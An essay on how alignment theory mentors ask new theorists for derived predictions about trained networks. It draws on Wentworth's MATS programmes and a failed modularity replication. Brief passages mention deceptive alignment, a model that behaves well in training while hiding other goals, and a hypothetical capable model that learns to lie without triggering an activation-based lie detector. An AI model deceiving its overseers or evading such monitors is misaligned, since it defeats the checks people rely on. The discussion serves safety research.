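# Asking junior alignment theorists to predict what trained neural networks will do

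## Why alignment theory lacks correction from experiments, and what counts as a prediction

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the aims their designers intend. Some alignment researchers run experiments in which they train models, look inside them and measure how they behave. Others work on theory. They write definitions, prove theorems and make conjectures about learning systems and agents in general, hoping the results will still hold for systems far more capable than today's. A set of these definitions, theorems and conjectures is called a *framework*. Theorists can develop a framework for years without checking it against a real system, so some mentors ask new theorists to connect their work to current machine learning systems, either by predicting the result of an experiment or by working with someone who runs experiments.

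Suppose a mentee brings a theorem about agents which says that anything that controls its surroundings as well as possible must carry a model of them. That is roughly the slogan of the Good Regulator theorem. *Selection Theorems*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists it among the existing results on what kinds of agent a process such as evolution or training will favour. The mentor accepts the proof, then describes a small network the two of them could train this week to keep a simulated pole upright on a cart. The network would see the pole's angle at each moment but never its speed. The mentor asks what they should find inside it.

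The mentee now has to settle several questions that the theorem left open. The theorem is about an optimal controller, but a real network only does fairly well. "Carries a model" could be a claim about the numbers inside the network, or only about which pushes go with which positions of the pole. If it is about the numbers inside, the mentee has to specify which numbers, and how to work out a speed from them.

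A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers (the pole's angle) into output numbers (how hard to push the cart). Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers in the calculation, perhaps a few hundred in a toy network and billions in a large language model. The *loss* is a single number that measures how badly the network does at its task. In *training*, a procedure called the *optimiser* repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters in whichever direction lowers the loss. *Activations* are the intermediate results the network computes between a particular input and its output. Parameters are fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input, so someone looking for the pole's current speed inside the network would look among the activations. A *trained network* is one whose parameters an optimiser has set using data, as opposed to the idealised agent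 or learner in a theorem.

### How a wrong framework survives

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can check it. Some work can be checked by whether a number goes up, and most science can be checked with experiments and proofs. What he calls conceptual research can't be checked in either way, so people evaluate it by thinking and arguing about it. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside this category because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include efforts to formalise agency and reasoning under logical uncertainty (how to hold degrees of belief about mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted). He thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging such work, and that disagreements about it last much longer than those in the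 experimental sciences.

Formalised agency belongs on that list even though it often comes with proofs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while deciding what a research result implies is a fuzzy one. A framework can therefore be mathematically correct but mistaken or irrelevant as an account of trained networks, and checking its proofs won't reveal this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this gap as an open research problem, and in its *Learning Theory* agenda it asks for guarantees about agents that can run on real hardware, rather than about stand-ins such as Solomonoff inductors, which are idealised learners that no computer can implement exactly.

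Researchers trying to make AI systems more capable usually find out quickly when an idea is bad, because they can train a model, score it on a benchmark and adjust. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, alignment researchers can't wait to see whether a deployed model does something misaligned, since that could be catastrophic. They have to study proxies instead and judge how well the results will apply to deployed models. The paper is about handing alignment research to AI agents, but this part of the argument applies just as well to people. Its historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light waves to travel through. Physicists dropped the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Alignment theory is, if anything, harder to test. Michelson and Morley could look for the aether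 in their own laboratory, since it would have been there if it existed, but nobody has yet built the systems that many alignment theorists have in mind.

Few people can catch mistakes by reading the work, either. Alignment is a young field, and Carlsmith counts the shortage of experts who can give feedback among the obstacles to automating alignment research. He also notes that some of the isolation from experiments is temporary. Ideas about deceptive alignment (a model that behaves well in training while hiding other goals) began as pure argument, and researchers became better able to test them as models grew more capable. A framework that can't be tested today might be testable in two years, but only if somebody has worked out what would count as a test.

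These problems are worse for a newcomer. An experienced theorist has usually seen several favourite ideas fail, has colleagues to argue with, and has some sense of where arguments tend to go wrong. A mentee may have one idea and a few months. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, addressed to a mentored alignment research programme now called MATS, argues that universities pass on research method by "osmosis" from advisers over several years, which a short programme cannot do. It proposes more seminars on the philosophy of science. One critic of the letter had more confidence in practice, replying that software engineering lets people run experiments very quickly, "which makes it harder to be wrong." In its own reply, MATS listed "forming testable hypotheses" among the skills it tries to develop.

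In the comments under *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a participant's account of one theorist's training programme, the organiser of the workshops recalled a more basic failing. Many participants had turned an intuitive concept into a formal definition without conjecturing what followed from it: "they didn't have an actual claim." An experiment can't test a definition until someone derives a claim from it.

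### Predictions, derived and otherwise

People use the word "prediction" loosely in these discussions. An *advance prediction* is a claim about an experiment's result that someone writes down before anyone knows the result. For example, a student might write on Monday that a digit classifier with twice as many parameters will make fewer errors, then train the larger network on Tuesday. An advance prediction doesn't have to involve a framework.

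A *derived prediction* is an advance prediction that follows from a framework plus stated assumptions, so that its failure counts against one of them. For the pole on the cart it might run as follows:

- The best controllers carry a model of what they control.
- This network has trained to somewhere near the best possible performance.
- Whatever the network models, a weighted sum of its activations will recover.
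- So some weighted sum of the activations will track the pole's speed.

If no weighted sum does, then at least one of the three premises is false. The premises about training and about weighted sums are *auxiliary assumptions*, extra assumptions that carry the theorist from an idealised setting to a particular network or measurement. AISI gives an example from scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge. Some proofs there describe what happens at a game-theoretic equilibrium, where no party could do better by changing its strategy. The guarantee reaches a trained system only on the auxiliary assumption that training has converged closely enough. (A theorist can also blame a failed prediction on such an assumption and keep the framework, sometimes rightly.)

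*Accommodation* is using a framework to explain a result that is already known. For example, a language model that learns sentences of the form "A is B" may then be unable to answer questions that run from B to A, which researchers call the reversal curse. Someone might explain this afterward by saying that the model "latched onto a brittle shortcut". AISI uses that phrase as its example of the post-hoc stories that pass for explanations of such failures, and contrasts them with quantitative theories that could have predicted the failure in advance. The shortcut story may well be true, but it would have fitted many other failures equally well.

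### What a successful prediction is worth

Even a derived prediction that comes true can be nearly worthless as evidence, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a theorist starts out 20% confident in a framework, and the framework implies a certain result with 90% probability. The other 80% of the theorist's confidence goes to rival theories. Now suppose that the result would also be 80% likely if one of the rivals were true. By Bayes' rule, a success raises the framework's probability to

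0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82,

or about 22%. The experiment came out as predicted and the theorist has learned almost nothing. If the result had been only 10% likely under the rivals, the same success would give 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%.

| Probability of the result under rival theories | Framework's probability after success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22% | 11% |
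| 10% | 69% | 3% |

The difference can be measured in bits, where the result of one fair coin toss gives one bit of information. Wentworth, in *MATS Models*, an account of his training methods in the summer of 2022, notes that testing whether a hypothesis is true or false yields at most one bit. With the numbers above, testing the prediction that the rivals share yields on average less than a hundredth of a bit about whether the framework is true, while testing the unshared prediction yields about 0.36 bits, roughly forty times as much.

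The pole's speed belongs in the top row. An engineer with no theory of agents would also expect to find it, because a controller can hardly keep a pole upright without estimating how fast it is falling. To reach the bottom row, the mentee would have to derive something that a person without the theorem would not have guessed, such as a particular arrangement of the activations. Philosophers of science have used the same standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a proposal that a prediction is novel when the best available rival theory does not imply it. On that view, the odd drift of Mercury's orbit was a novel prediction of Einstein's relativity, although astronomers already knew about it, because it did not follow straightforwardly from Newtonian mechanics.

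The calculation does not include dates, so why should a mentor care whether the prediction came first? John Maynard Keynes thought it made no difference. He argued that a hypothesis proposed before the data usually has some independent reason behind it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, supports the hypothesis. The philosopher Patrick Maher offered a thought experiment suggesting that timing does matter. One person sees 99 coin tosses, recites them back and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts all hundred in advance and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone trusts the second person's prediction for the last toss more, since a run like that suggests a reliable method. Colin Howson argued that data can sometimes support a hypothesis built to fit them. In his example, someone draws tickets from an urn and uses the draws to estimate the share of black ones.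 The estimate comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well.

Howson's example works because a trusted model of the urn leaves only one number to fill in. New alignment frameworks seldom offer this, because their terms are loose and they can be mapped onto a network in many ways. For them, the 90% is the weak point of the calculation. Before the experiment, a theorist may not know what the framework implies. Afterwards, it is very easy to feel that it implied the observed result all along. Writing the prediction down first commits the theorist to the number while the result could still embarrass them. It also gives other people an accurate record of what was predicted. *State of the field*, a paper on why novel prediction matters, quotes the view that claiming to have predicted a result one only accommodated is like fabricating results, and observes that this reaction makes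 sense only if accommodation gives a theory less support than prediction does.

### Three demands that sound alike

A mentor who asks for more contact with experiments may mean any of three things, and a mentee can do one of them while believing they did another.

A mentee asked what the framework predicts must give a derived prediction. This requires finding a claim in the framework, listing the auxiliary assumptions, and working out a result that could fail to appear. Much of the benefit may come before anyone trains a network, when the mentee finds that the framework has no consequences for the case or that two of its definitions contradict each other about it.

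Asking the mentee to guess how an experiment will turn out is different from asking what their framework predicts. An engineer who has trained hundreds of networks may guess very well without any theory. Keeping score of such guesses is useful because it teaches people how much to trust their intuitions about trained networks. But a good score is evidence for a framework only if the guesses came from it, and a bad score need not count against it.

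Theorists can also run experiments alongside their theory, which requires no prediction. In *MATS Models*, Wentworth argues for this on the grounds that the space of possible theories is enormous and almost all of them are wrong or useless, so a theorist needs a great deal of information, which can be easily obtained from the physical world. Experiment without theory fails too, because nobody could run enough experiments to map a complicated world blindly. He therefore pairs theorists with experimentalists, and prefers experiments that give a useful view of a system to experiments that return a yes or a no. A surprise in the data can be the best outcome, since it gives the theorist something new to explain. But the explanation is then an accommodation, and the theorist must derive a new prediction from it before it counts for much.

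Only a few programmes and research teams have documented asking junior theorists for predictions, and much of the record is what mentors and participants remember. No study has compared mentees who were asked for predictions with mentees who were not. The evidence consists of individual cases, in which readers can at least check what the theorist derived, what the theorist guessed, and how the experiment turned out.

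## How theory mentors have built experiments into training

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, mentored two MATS cohorts in 2022. *MATS Models* covers the summer cohort, and *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* describes the autumn cohort day by day. Together they show how he tried to keep new theorists in contact with real systems. He seldom did this by asking them to predict an experiment's result, because he distrusts experiments that give only a yes-or-no answer.

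### Teams of three

In the summer cohort, participants worked in teams of three. Each team had a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helped the theorist explain ideas and then wrote them up for other people.

To justify pairing the first two, Wentworth starts with Jason Crawford's account of how researchers invented the transistor. They noticed semiconductors behaving oddly, thought up a theory to explain it, and built a device that should have worked if the theory was right. The device behaved differently, so they went back to theorising to explain the new result. Wentworth wants to alternate between theory and experiment in the same way to narrow down the possible theories. If it takes 40 yes-or-no choices to specify a theory, there are about a trillion candidates, and picking out the right one takes 40 bits of information.

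Theory in turn reduces the number of experiments needed. Suppose 40 features of a network might each affect how it behaves. Trying every combination would take a trillion experiments, but if a theory implies that only three of the features matter, eight are enough. Wentworth would happily take people who can do both theory and experiment, but he finds that few people have even two of the three skills of theory, experiment and writing. Experimentalists are the easiest to recruit because their experience shows on a CV. Theorists are the hardest to recognise because aspiring theorists are usually bad at explaining their ideas.

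The third member helps with the explaining. Wentworth credits Nate Soares, another alignment theorist, with the claim that turning a vague intuition into mathematics takes at most two people, and that the second should only facilitate. The facilitator asks for examples and repeats the idea back, but doesn't suggest improvements or argue about whether the idea is right, because a clever colleague can easily replace a half-formed intuition with a different one. Wentworth limits groups to three people because in a larger group somebody usually ends up watching.

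This arrangement could let a theorist leave all the experiments to a teammate. Wentworth tries to prevent that by encouraging everyone to do some of everything. For example, the experimentalist must make sure the code gets written, but the others should write some of it. The facilitator also matters for prediction, because until other people can apply a framework, only its inventor can say what it implies, and the inventor is the person most tempted to change the answer after a failed experiment.

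### Getting from an idea to a claim

Participants also practised the skills in workshops. In the conjecture workshop, they worked in pairs. One person tried to turn an intuition into a mathematical statement while the other kept demanding concrete examples. Wentworth tells the second person to be annoying about this, because in his experience almost nobody is annoying enough.

His worked example is a party. The host wants ten people, who could all be doing other things, in one room on a particular night, so the host has to send ten invitations with the same time and place. The general claim is that a system that steers the world into a small set of outcomes has to take actions that are consistent with one another. The pair then decides what kind of mathematical object each word refers to, such as a probability distribution over where everybody ends up. Finally, they "wiggle" the example by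 changing whatever the mathematics leaves free and checking whether it is also free in the story. The host can change the colour of one invitation but not the date, so if the formal statement treats colour and date alike, the pair has to fix it.

Some claims fail at this stage, before anyone uses a computer. Wentworth quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who would imagine an object that met each condition of a theorem as mathematicians explained it to him. He pictured a ball, which turned green and grew hair as they added conditions. When they stated the theorem, he checked whether it was true of the ball.

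The workshop went badly in the autumn. In a comment under the participant's account, Wentworth called it the only one whose implementation he had "qualitatively messed up". He explained that a conjecture usually needs two sets of properties, one that people assume and another that they derive from the first. In the party example, someone might assume that each guest acts only on their own invitation and that all ten guests turn up together, then derive that the invitations agree, which anyone can check by reading them. The participants who had a definition but no claim had only done the equivalent of defining "steering".

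The participant's experience that week fits this diagnosis. He enjoyed an earlier session on finding a formal definition for the boundary of an agent, and was surprised at how easily ideas came. On the day of the conjecture workshop he couldn't quickly think of a suitable claim, so he practised on a statement that "didn't really make sense". An experimentalist could not have helped him at that point. Wentworth had run the workshop before with people chosen differently, who had needed different help.

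### Testing claims on juries, toy tracks and programs

Once a mentee has a claim, the easiest test is to compare it with what people already know. In the Existing Evidence exercise, participants take a theory and ask what they would already expect to see in the world if it were true. In the autumn version, they took an alignment strategy and looked for its closest real-world analogy. Wentworth's example was debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. He compared it to jury trials and thought juries' mistakes were a bad sign for the proposal. The participant was inclined to agree, though he wanted to hear the best case for debate first. He also found that some proposals had no good analogy.

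Participants in this exercise know how the analogy turned out before they choose it. Someone who likes debate could choose arguments between scientists instead of jury trials and reach a more favorable conclusion. The comparison with trials also relies on a large auxiliary assumption that AI debates would go wrong for the same reasons trials do. The exercise can quickly reveal problems with an idea, but a reassuring result is only weak evidence that the idea is sound.

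Two of Wentworth's other exercises required a numerical prediction, though neither was about alignment. In the first week of the autumn programme, he put a curved toy-car track on a table and asked small groups where to place a cup to catch a metal ball released at the top. They could ask for measurements and aimed to succeed on the first try.

School physics gives an answer. Suppose the ball slides down the track without friction through a height h, leaves it horizontally, and falls a further height H to the floor. It lands at a distance of

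2 × √(h × H)

from the end of the track. With a 50 cm drop on the track and an 80 cm table, that is about 126 cm. But a ball on a track rolls, and a solid ball that rolls without slipping puts two-sevenths of its energy into spinning. It leaves the track more slowly and lands at about 107 cm. A group that used the first figure would miss the cup by nearly 20 cm, even though nothing was wrong with its theory of motion. The mistake was in an auxiliary assumption that the group may not have noticed making.

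In the other exercise, from the summer, participants estimated how long each part of a program would take and then ran it. They assumed the computer did a billion steps a second. For example, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about a billion multiplications, so they would have guessed one second. The exercise gives people practice at guessing and doesn't test any framework, but they find out almost at once how wrong they were.

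### An experiment week on a digit classifier

The autumn cohort spent its second week on an experiment with trained networks. Participants read a series of posts about "basin broadness", meaning how wide and flat the region around a trained solution is in the loss landscape (the network's error as a function of its parameters). They also trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset.

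The participants' main task was to measure how flat their own network's solution was. One way is to compute the Hessian, a table of numbers that describes how the loss curves as the parameters change. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, and an eigenvalue of zero means the loss has no curvature in that direction. Participants could instead measure how the network's outputs changed with its parameters, and look for parameter changes that did not affect the outputs.

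This is harder than it sounds because a digit classifier with one layer of 100 hidden units has 79,510 parameters, so its Hessian has more than six billion entries. People normally use linear algebra to avoid writing them all out.

A mentee could have made a derived prediction here. Suppose 60 pixels near the corners are black in every training image. The network multiplies the parameters attached to those pixels by zero, so they can't affect the loss. With 100 hidden units, at least 6,000 eigenvalues must be zero. If the mentee finds fewer, the code probably has a bug. If the mentee finds 30,000, something else is also making the solution flat, and the mentee can look at the directions involved to find out what.

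On the third day, participants read abstracts of machine learning papers and looked for ways the experiments might have measured something other than what their authors intended. On the fourth, they returned to their own networks and made lots of graphs to work out what they had measured two days earlier. The participant found both days of practical work difficult and didn't get very far on either. He took this as a warning that he might need to get better at experiments, and by the end of the programme he had decided that he preferred theory and writing for now.

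Another member of the cohort remembered struggling with the same exercises. Wentworth agreed that many of them had needed more time, and recommended his lectures on applied linear algebra, which he had recorded too late for this group. Most sessions had lasted about an hour. The week is therefore weak evidence about whether experiments improve a theorist's ideas, because this theorist never got a result. In *MATS Models*, Wentworth writes that people report getting a lot from doing each workshop once, but that he has no idea whether the skills last.

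### The case against yes-or-no experiments

In another summer exercise, Fast Experiment Design, participants took a concept and looked for quick ways to probe it that would show them more than a yes or a no. For example, a theorist might suspect that all the information in a network passes through a one-dimensional bottleneck at some point. Listing the largest singular values of a suitable matrix would show how strongly signals pass along different directions. One large value followed by tiny ones would confirm the suspicion, while three large values would reveal a three-dimensional bottleneck that a yes-or-no test would miss. Participants found this way of thinking hard to learn without help, and the exercise depended heavily on Wentworth's feedback.

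He makes the general argument in an essay from the same year, *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*. Some years earlier he had worked as a data scientist at a startup that was trying to get more visitors to sign up. The company showed different versions of its pages to different visitors and compared how many clicked through. Now and then a change made a difference of 10% or so. Then Wentworth noticed something odd about how much daily sign-ups varied, and went through the server logs. Several times a day, a burst of traffic slowed the site down by seconds. A delay of 300 milliseconds cut click-through by 30%, and a delay of seconds cut it by more than 80%. (He admits in a footnote that he invented these figures, and that only the outline of the story is true.)

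This changed what the earlier experiments meant. When the company swapped two screens, clicks had risen because the swap put an extra screen before the slow one, which hid some of the delay. People had concluded that visitors cared more about one screen's content. Other results were probably noise, because the company had analyzed visitors as independent when a single slowdown affected many of them at once.

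Wentworth concludes that experiments usually fail to measure what the experimenter intended. In one of his examples, AI researchers train a network to reach a coin at the end of a video game level, then move the coin and see whether the network still goes to it. Either way, the behaviour probably depends on something they hadn't thought of, so they learn very little about what they wanted to know from a yes or no alone. He thinks precise predictions have the same problem. Someone who wants to forecast a shift in political influence in Russia can write down a clear question about a particular law, but the answer may have little to do with influence.

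His remedy is to measure many things at once. A correlation between two variables doesn't show which causes the other, but measuring a third can help. If A and B are unrelated to each other but both are related to C, C is probably not the cause of both, since a common cause would normally make A and B rise and fall together. Wentworth also argues that instruments matter more than single experiments. Edward Jenner's trial of the first vaccine led to no other vaccines for almost a century, whereas Louis Pasteur, who could watch bacteria under a microscope, helped produce several in quick succession.

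A commenter under the essay argued that this was bad advice because researchers who measure everything end up data mining. He thought they would do better to run a controlled experiment on one question, then rule out other explanations one at a time. To prevent data mining, medical journals require researchers to state their hypothesis in advance. If a mentee tests 100 unrelated quantities at the usual 5% threshold, about five will look significant by chance, and the probability that at least one will is over 99%. A later reader raised the same worry in a review of *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*.

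One of Wentworth's examples fits the commenter's method better than his own. In a story told by Feynman, an experimenter wanted rats to choose a door by counting along a corridor, but they kept going back to the door where the food had been. He painted the doors alike, then disguised the smell of the food, then covered the corridor to hide the lights. The rats could still find the old door until he set the corridor in sand, which kept them from telling by the sound of the floor. Each step was a controlled test with a yes-or-no answer.

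But that method works only if someone eventually lists the right explanation. Nobody at the startup had thought of delays, and Wentworth found them because he looked through logs that recorded far more than clicks. Another commenter suggested combining the two methods by first looking at everything to form a specific hypothesis, then testing it in a new controlled experiment and publishing only that experiment. The objector replied that in medical research the second step often doesn't happen because it costs too much. Cost is also a problem with very large models, but a theorist can train another copy of a digit classifier from a different random start in minutes. Someone who spots a pattern in one network can then write down a prediction and check it in the next.

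Wentworth goes further in one place and overstates his case. He argues that people who understand an experiment well enough to measure exactly what they intend can usually predict the result too, and so learn nothing from it. But Michelson and Morley asked one question with an instrument they understood, and the answer surprised nearly everyone. Many drug trials also measure what their designers intended and have disappointing results.

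His complaint is really that a single yes or no contains little information, and a derived prediction can contain much more. A mentee who predicts the whole list of eigenvalues for a digit classifier can be wrong in thousands of ways. A rival theory is unlikely to match such a list by luck, and if the prediction fails, the mentee can see where.

Wentworth makes a yes-or-no prediction himself in the same essay. He read only the abstract of a study on young poison frogs, which suggested that genes might partly explain why activity levels ran in families, and guessed that the researchers had not isolated genetic effects. He then opened the paper and found that the study used 17 frogs, and that fathers carry their tadpoles to small pools, so siblings may share an early environment as well as genes. The guess held up, but he expects most papers to have such problems, so this success adds little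 support for his rule.

### What programmes ask for now

The theory programmes of 2025 and 2026 mostly advertise for mathematical ability and let each mentor decide how much mentees are involved with experiments. MATS describes the aim of its autumn 2026 theory track as "durable conceptual progress rather than experimental results on today's models". It argues that larger versions of current experiments won't answer some of the hardest questions, such as those about agency and trust. Fellows have ten weeks to produce something concrete, such as a paper, a formal result or a conceptual write-up.

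Several mentors on that track build in experiments anyway. One stream studies how AI systems could prove that their outputs are correct, and its papers often combine a theorem with an experiment, sometimes on tiny "fruit-fly" models. Another continues work on how transformers represent belief states, and is open to both mathematicians and engineers. In a London stream, fellows look for ways to use a system's structure to calculate quantities that people normally estimate by random sampling. MATS describes these projects as "theoretical in flavour", but anyone can check the results by running the sampling and comparing the two numbers.

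Iliad, which organises programmes in applied mathematics for alignment, relies more on mentors to connect theory with experiment. For a six-week residency in early 2026, PIBBSS and Iliad promised mentors with a record of "connecting deep mathematics with empirical machine learning". Residents had to finish with a research proposal, which did not need to contain any results. Iliad's *Announcement* of the programmes that followed says it will select people for technical excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. The PIBBSS fellowship that starts in Cape Town in November 2026 draws on a wider range of fields, including neuroscience and philosophy. Its fellows develop a project with a mentor and present it at a closing symposium.

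Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason), offers ten weeks of graduate-level mathematics. According to *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, the visible results of an earlier round were mainly a website and posts on the forum LessWrong. Readers there can find errors in a proof but have no measurement to compare it with.

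Some groups closer to machine learning routinely expect experiments. Principia, a research group in London, offers a six-month post with the deep learning theorist Andrew Saxe. Its advertisement, *Research Fellow*, calls for "mathematically clean, empirically grounded models" and lists experiments among the duties. Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment, hires staff rather than mentees. Its January 2026 job listing, *Research Scientist*, lists duties that include running experiments on models ranging from hundreds of parameters to tens of billions, and keeping detailed logs of the experiments. According to Timaeus' *Research Scientist and Research Engineer Roles*, applicants don't need to know the theory in depth. Like Wentworth, the group is willing to hire people for their skill in one half of the work and let them learn the other half from colleagues.

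Other mentors ask for no empirical predictions. Richard Ngo, who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, writes on his MATS stream page, *Richard Ngo*, that his only constraint is that mentees aim for "a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting". He wants to develop vague concepts such as trust and identity until they can seed new scientific paradigms. On this view, it is too early to ask for predictions because the terms needed to state them don't exist yet. That may well be right for a new idea, but it gives mentees no way to tell whether a concept needs more development or will never be useful.

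Abram Demski co-wrote *Embedded Agency*. His mentees work on when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and they need to be able to read and write proofs. He gives a more specific reason in MATS's *Abram Demski*, where he warns that intelligent agents "can negate otherwise-robust empirical patterns", often on purpose. Suppose researchers find that every model they catch lying shows the same pattern of activations, and they use that pattern to detect lies. A more capable model with information about the detector might learn to lie without producing the pattern, and the researchers would have had no warning from their earlier experiments.

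This is a good reason not to assume that results from today's networks will hold for much more capable ones. It is a weaker reason not to test a framework that its author intends to cover all agents, since a small trained network that contradicted it would still be a counterexample. But Demski is partly asking when trust is justified, and an answer to that question need not imply anything about what a particular network will do. Experiments could still test the assumptions behind a safety argument, and he thinks researchers must keep track of those assumptions. In a second, more speculative line of work, he guesses what practical advice his theory will eventually produce and uses those guesses to suggest machine learning research that people could do soon.

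## Selection theorems: predicting modules and world models inside trained systems

A selection theorem is a result about the internal structure that a system must have, or will tend to have, because some process selected it. Natural selection keeps organisms that leave descendants, and an optimiser keeps parameter changes that lower the loss. If doing well under such a process requires a certain structure, a theorist could prove this once and then expect to find the structure in both bacteria and trained networks. This seems to be the kind of prediction a mentor might ask for, since someone can test it by training a network and looking inside.

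Wentworth, who named these results, has also described how one group of them, the coherence theorems, failed for financial markets. He discusses this in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview. The theorems imply that a system nobody can exploit for a guaranteed profit must act as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Financial markets are very hard to exploit, so Wentworth looked for a market's utility function. He then found a result in economics showing that even ideal markets need not have one.

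Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later hold 150 of each. They might then swap the two stocks at one for one or at two for one, depending on the trades they made along the way. Some sequences of trades leave more of the wealth with people who prefer Apple, which pushes up its price. A utility function that depends only on the holdings can't produce both exchange rates. The coherence theorems implicitly assume that preferences don't depend on history. Wentworth thinks that when real agents don't fit the mathematics of ideal agents, the mathematics probably needs fixing.

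Here a second piece of mathematics exposed the bad assumption, but exposing one in a claim about trained networks usually requires training some networks.

### Why bodies have organs and small networks don't

In 2022, Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and a third researcher, Avery, began looking for selection theorems about modularity at AI Safety Camp, where Wentworth mentored them. They were new to alignment research. According to the forum sequence that collects their posts, also called *Selection Theorems*, they continued the work afterwards with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism.

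The team began by asking why evolution produced modules in humans, such as a separate heart and liver, when computer imitations of evolution usually don't produce them. In these imitations, researchers make random changes to a population of small neural networks, copy the best ones and repeat. The resulting networks are usually tangles in which everything is connected to everything else. The team hoped that an answer might eventually help people find an AI system's goals in a separate part of the network, though they didn't claim to be close to that.

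A leading explanation for modularity in biology is *modularly varying goals*. The environment often changes in one respect at a time. If the climate gets colder while the food stays the same, an animal whose temperature control is separate from its digestion can adapt to the cold without changing its digestion.

Kashtan and Alon tested this in 2005 with an artificial retina four pixels wide and two pixels high. The network had to detect whether both halves of the retina contained one of a set of patterns. Networks that evolved with this one goal were not modular. When Kashtan and Alon kept switching the goal between "both halves" and "either half", they reported networks with one module for each half and a small final part that combined the two answers, so only the final part had to change when the goal did.

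The team tried to explain why this should happen. In a tangled network, changing one parameter disturbs many other things, so after a switch the optimiser may have to adjust nearly all the parameters. If the switch affects only one module with a tenth of the parameters, the optimiser searches a tenth as many dimensions, which should be much faster. Modular networks would then recover first after each switch, and selection would favour them.

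To turn this into a theorem, the team needed to define a modular change of goal. They proposed that a change from one task to another is modular if some network that solves the first can be made to solve the second by changing parameters inside only one module. A commenter objected that a large network often needs only 10% of its parameters to solve a task. It could use that 10% for the first task, then overwrite it with a solution to any second task and leave the idle 90% unchanged. Every change of goal would then count as modular, so the theory couldn't be used to identify the changes that ought to produce modules. The team agreed. The commenter suggested discarding idle parameters before applying the definition, but he expected it to be hard to decide which ones were idle.

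### Scoring a network's modularity

Kashtan and Alon measured modularity with a score called Q, and the team did the same. To calculate it, draw the network as points joined by lines and divide the points into groups. For each group, take the share of all lines that run inside the group and subtract the share that chance would put there:

Q = sum over groups of [ L / m − (d / 2m)² ]

Here m is the total number of lines, L is the number inside the group, and d is the number of line-ends attached to the group's points.

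Two triangles joined by one line have seven lines in total, and so 14 line-ends. Each triangle has three lines inside it and seven line-ends, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18. Treating each triangle as a group therefore gives a Q of about 0.36. Putting all six points into one group gives 1 − 1 = 0. Researchers search for the grouping with the highest Q and compare that Q with the scores of randomly wired networks.

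For a neural network, Q depends on which connections we count as lines. If two points in the first triangle connect to the same point in the second, with weights of +1 and −1, and the two starting points always have the same activation, the connections cancel and nothing gets through. Counting every connection gives eight lines and a Q of 0.25, while counting only those that carry information gives six lines and a Q of 0.5.

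The team ran into this problem with real networks, where a measure based on weight sizes and another based on derivatives (how much one node's output changes when another's does) gave very different answers. One could show statistically significant modularity in a network where the other showed none. Daniel Filan, who had published evidence of modules in larger networks, told the team that his group had repeated its experiments with a different measure and found no more modularity than expected by chance.

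On AXRP, the podcast Filan hosts, Wentworth told him that these graph measures were "hacky" and that a good definition would be about information flowing between subsystems. The team had been looking for such a definition. Mutual information, the obvious candidate, measures how much one part's activations reveal about another's, so it may be high for two parts that receive the same image but never communicate. Wentworth warned that a theorem about the wrong concept of modularity would need many assumptions and prove little.

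### A failed replication and a better hypothesis

The team tried to replicate the retina experiment and got non-modular networks with both fixed and switching goals. Changing the mutation rate, population size and selection method made no difference.

They used a simpler way of choosing which networks would reproduce than the original had, and they skipped a second experiment in which Kashtan and Alon had evolved logic circuits. Their result is therefore better evidence against the general theory than against the 2005 report. If switching goals makes evolving systems modular across biology, it shouldn't matter much how a simulation chooses parents. Kashtan still had his code and was happy to share it, so the team asked other people to try the logic circuits.

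After the failure, they re-examined their argument and found a gap they wished they had considered earlier. A network doesn't have to be modular to switch quickly between two particular goals. Some non-modular networks that solve one goal happen to be a tiny change away from solving the other, and repeatedly switching between the same two goals will select for those networks.

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013) fitted this explanation. It used almost the same retina task, but with a fixed goal and a penalty for connections, and modules appeared. When the researchers switched the goal once, the modular networks adapted faster than the non-modular ones. Modules seemed to help networks adapt to changes they had not already been through many times.

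This explanation was an accommodation, since the team knew both results before they thought of it. They also had a more mundane explanation, that their algorithm couldn't find modular solutions under any conditions. Modules should appear when the goal keeps changing and never repeats if repetition was the problem, but not if the algorithm was. The team now had a new prediction from the failed replication, more specific than the theory they started with.

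### Three of the ten experiments

The team now had several theories and only one person coding experiments. In the teams Wentworth put together for MATS that summer, each theorist had an experimentalist. McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery instead published a list of ten experiments and asked readers to run them.

One of the ten tests the new prediction in an image-recognition network trained to add two handwritten digits. During training, the experimenter keeps changing the target from the sum to a × (first digit) + b × (second digit), with new random values of a and b each time. The network can only infer these values from the loss. Because the arithmetic changes but the digit recognition doesn't, the network should develop a separate module for each digit and a small part that combines them. It should also score higher for modularity than a network trained with fixed values.

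This is close to a derived prediction, but it depends on the auxiliary assumptions that the optimiser can keep up with the changing goals and that the modularity score detects modules when they are there. The team's own comparison of measures had already cast doubt on the second, so a null result would have been hard to interpret.

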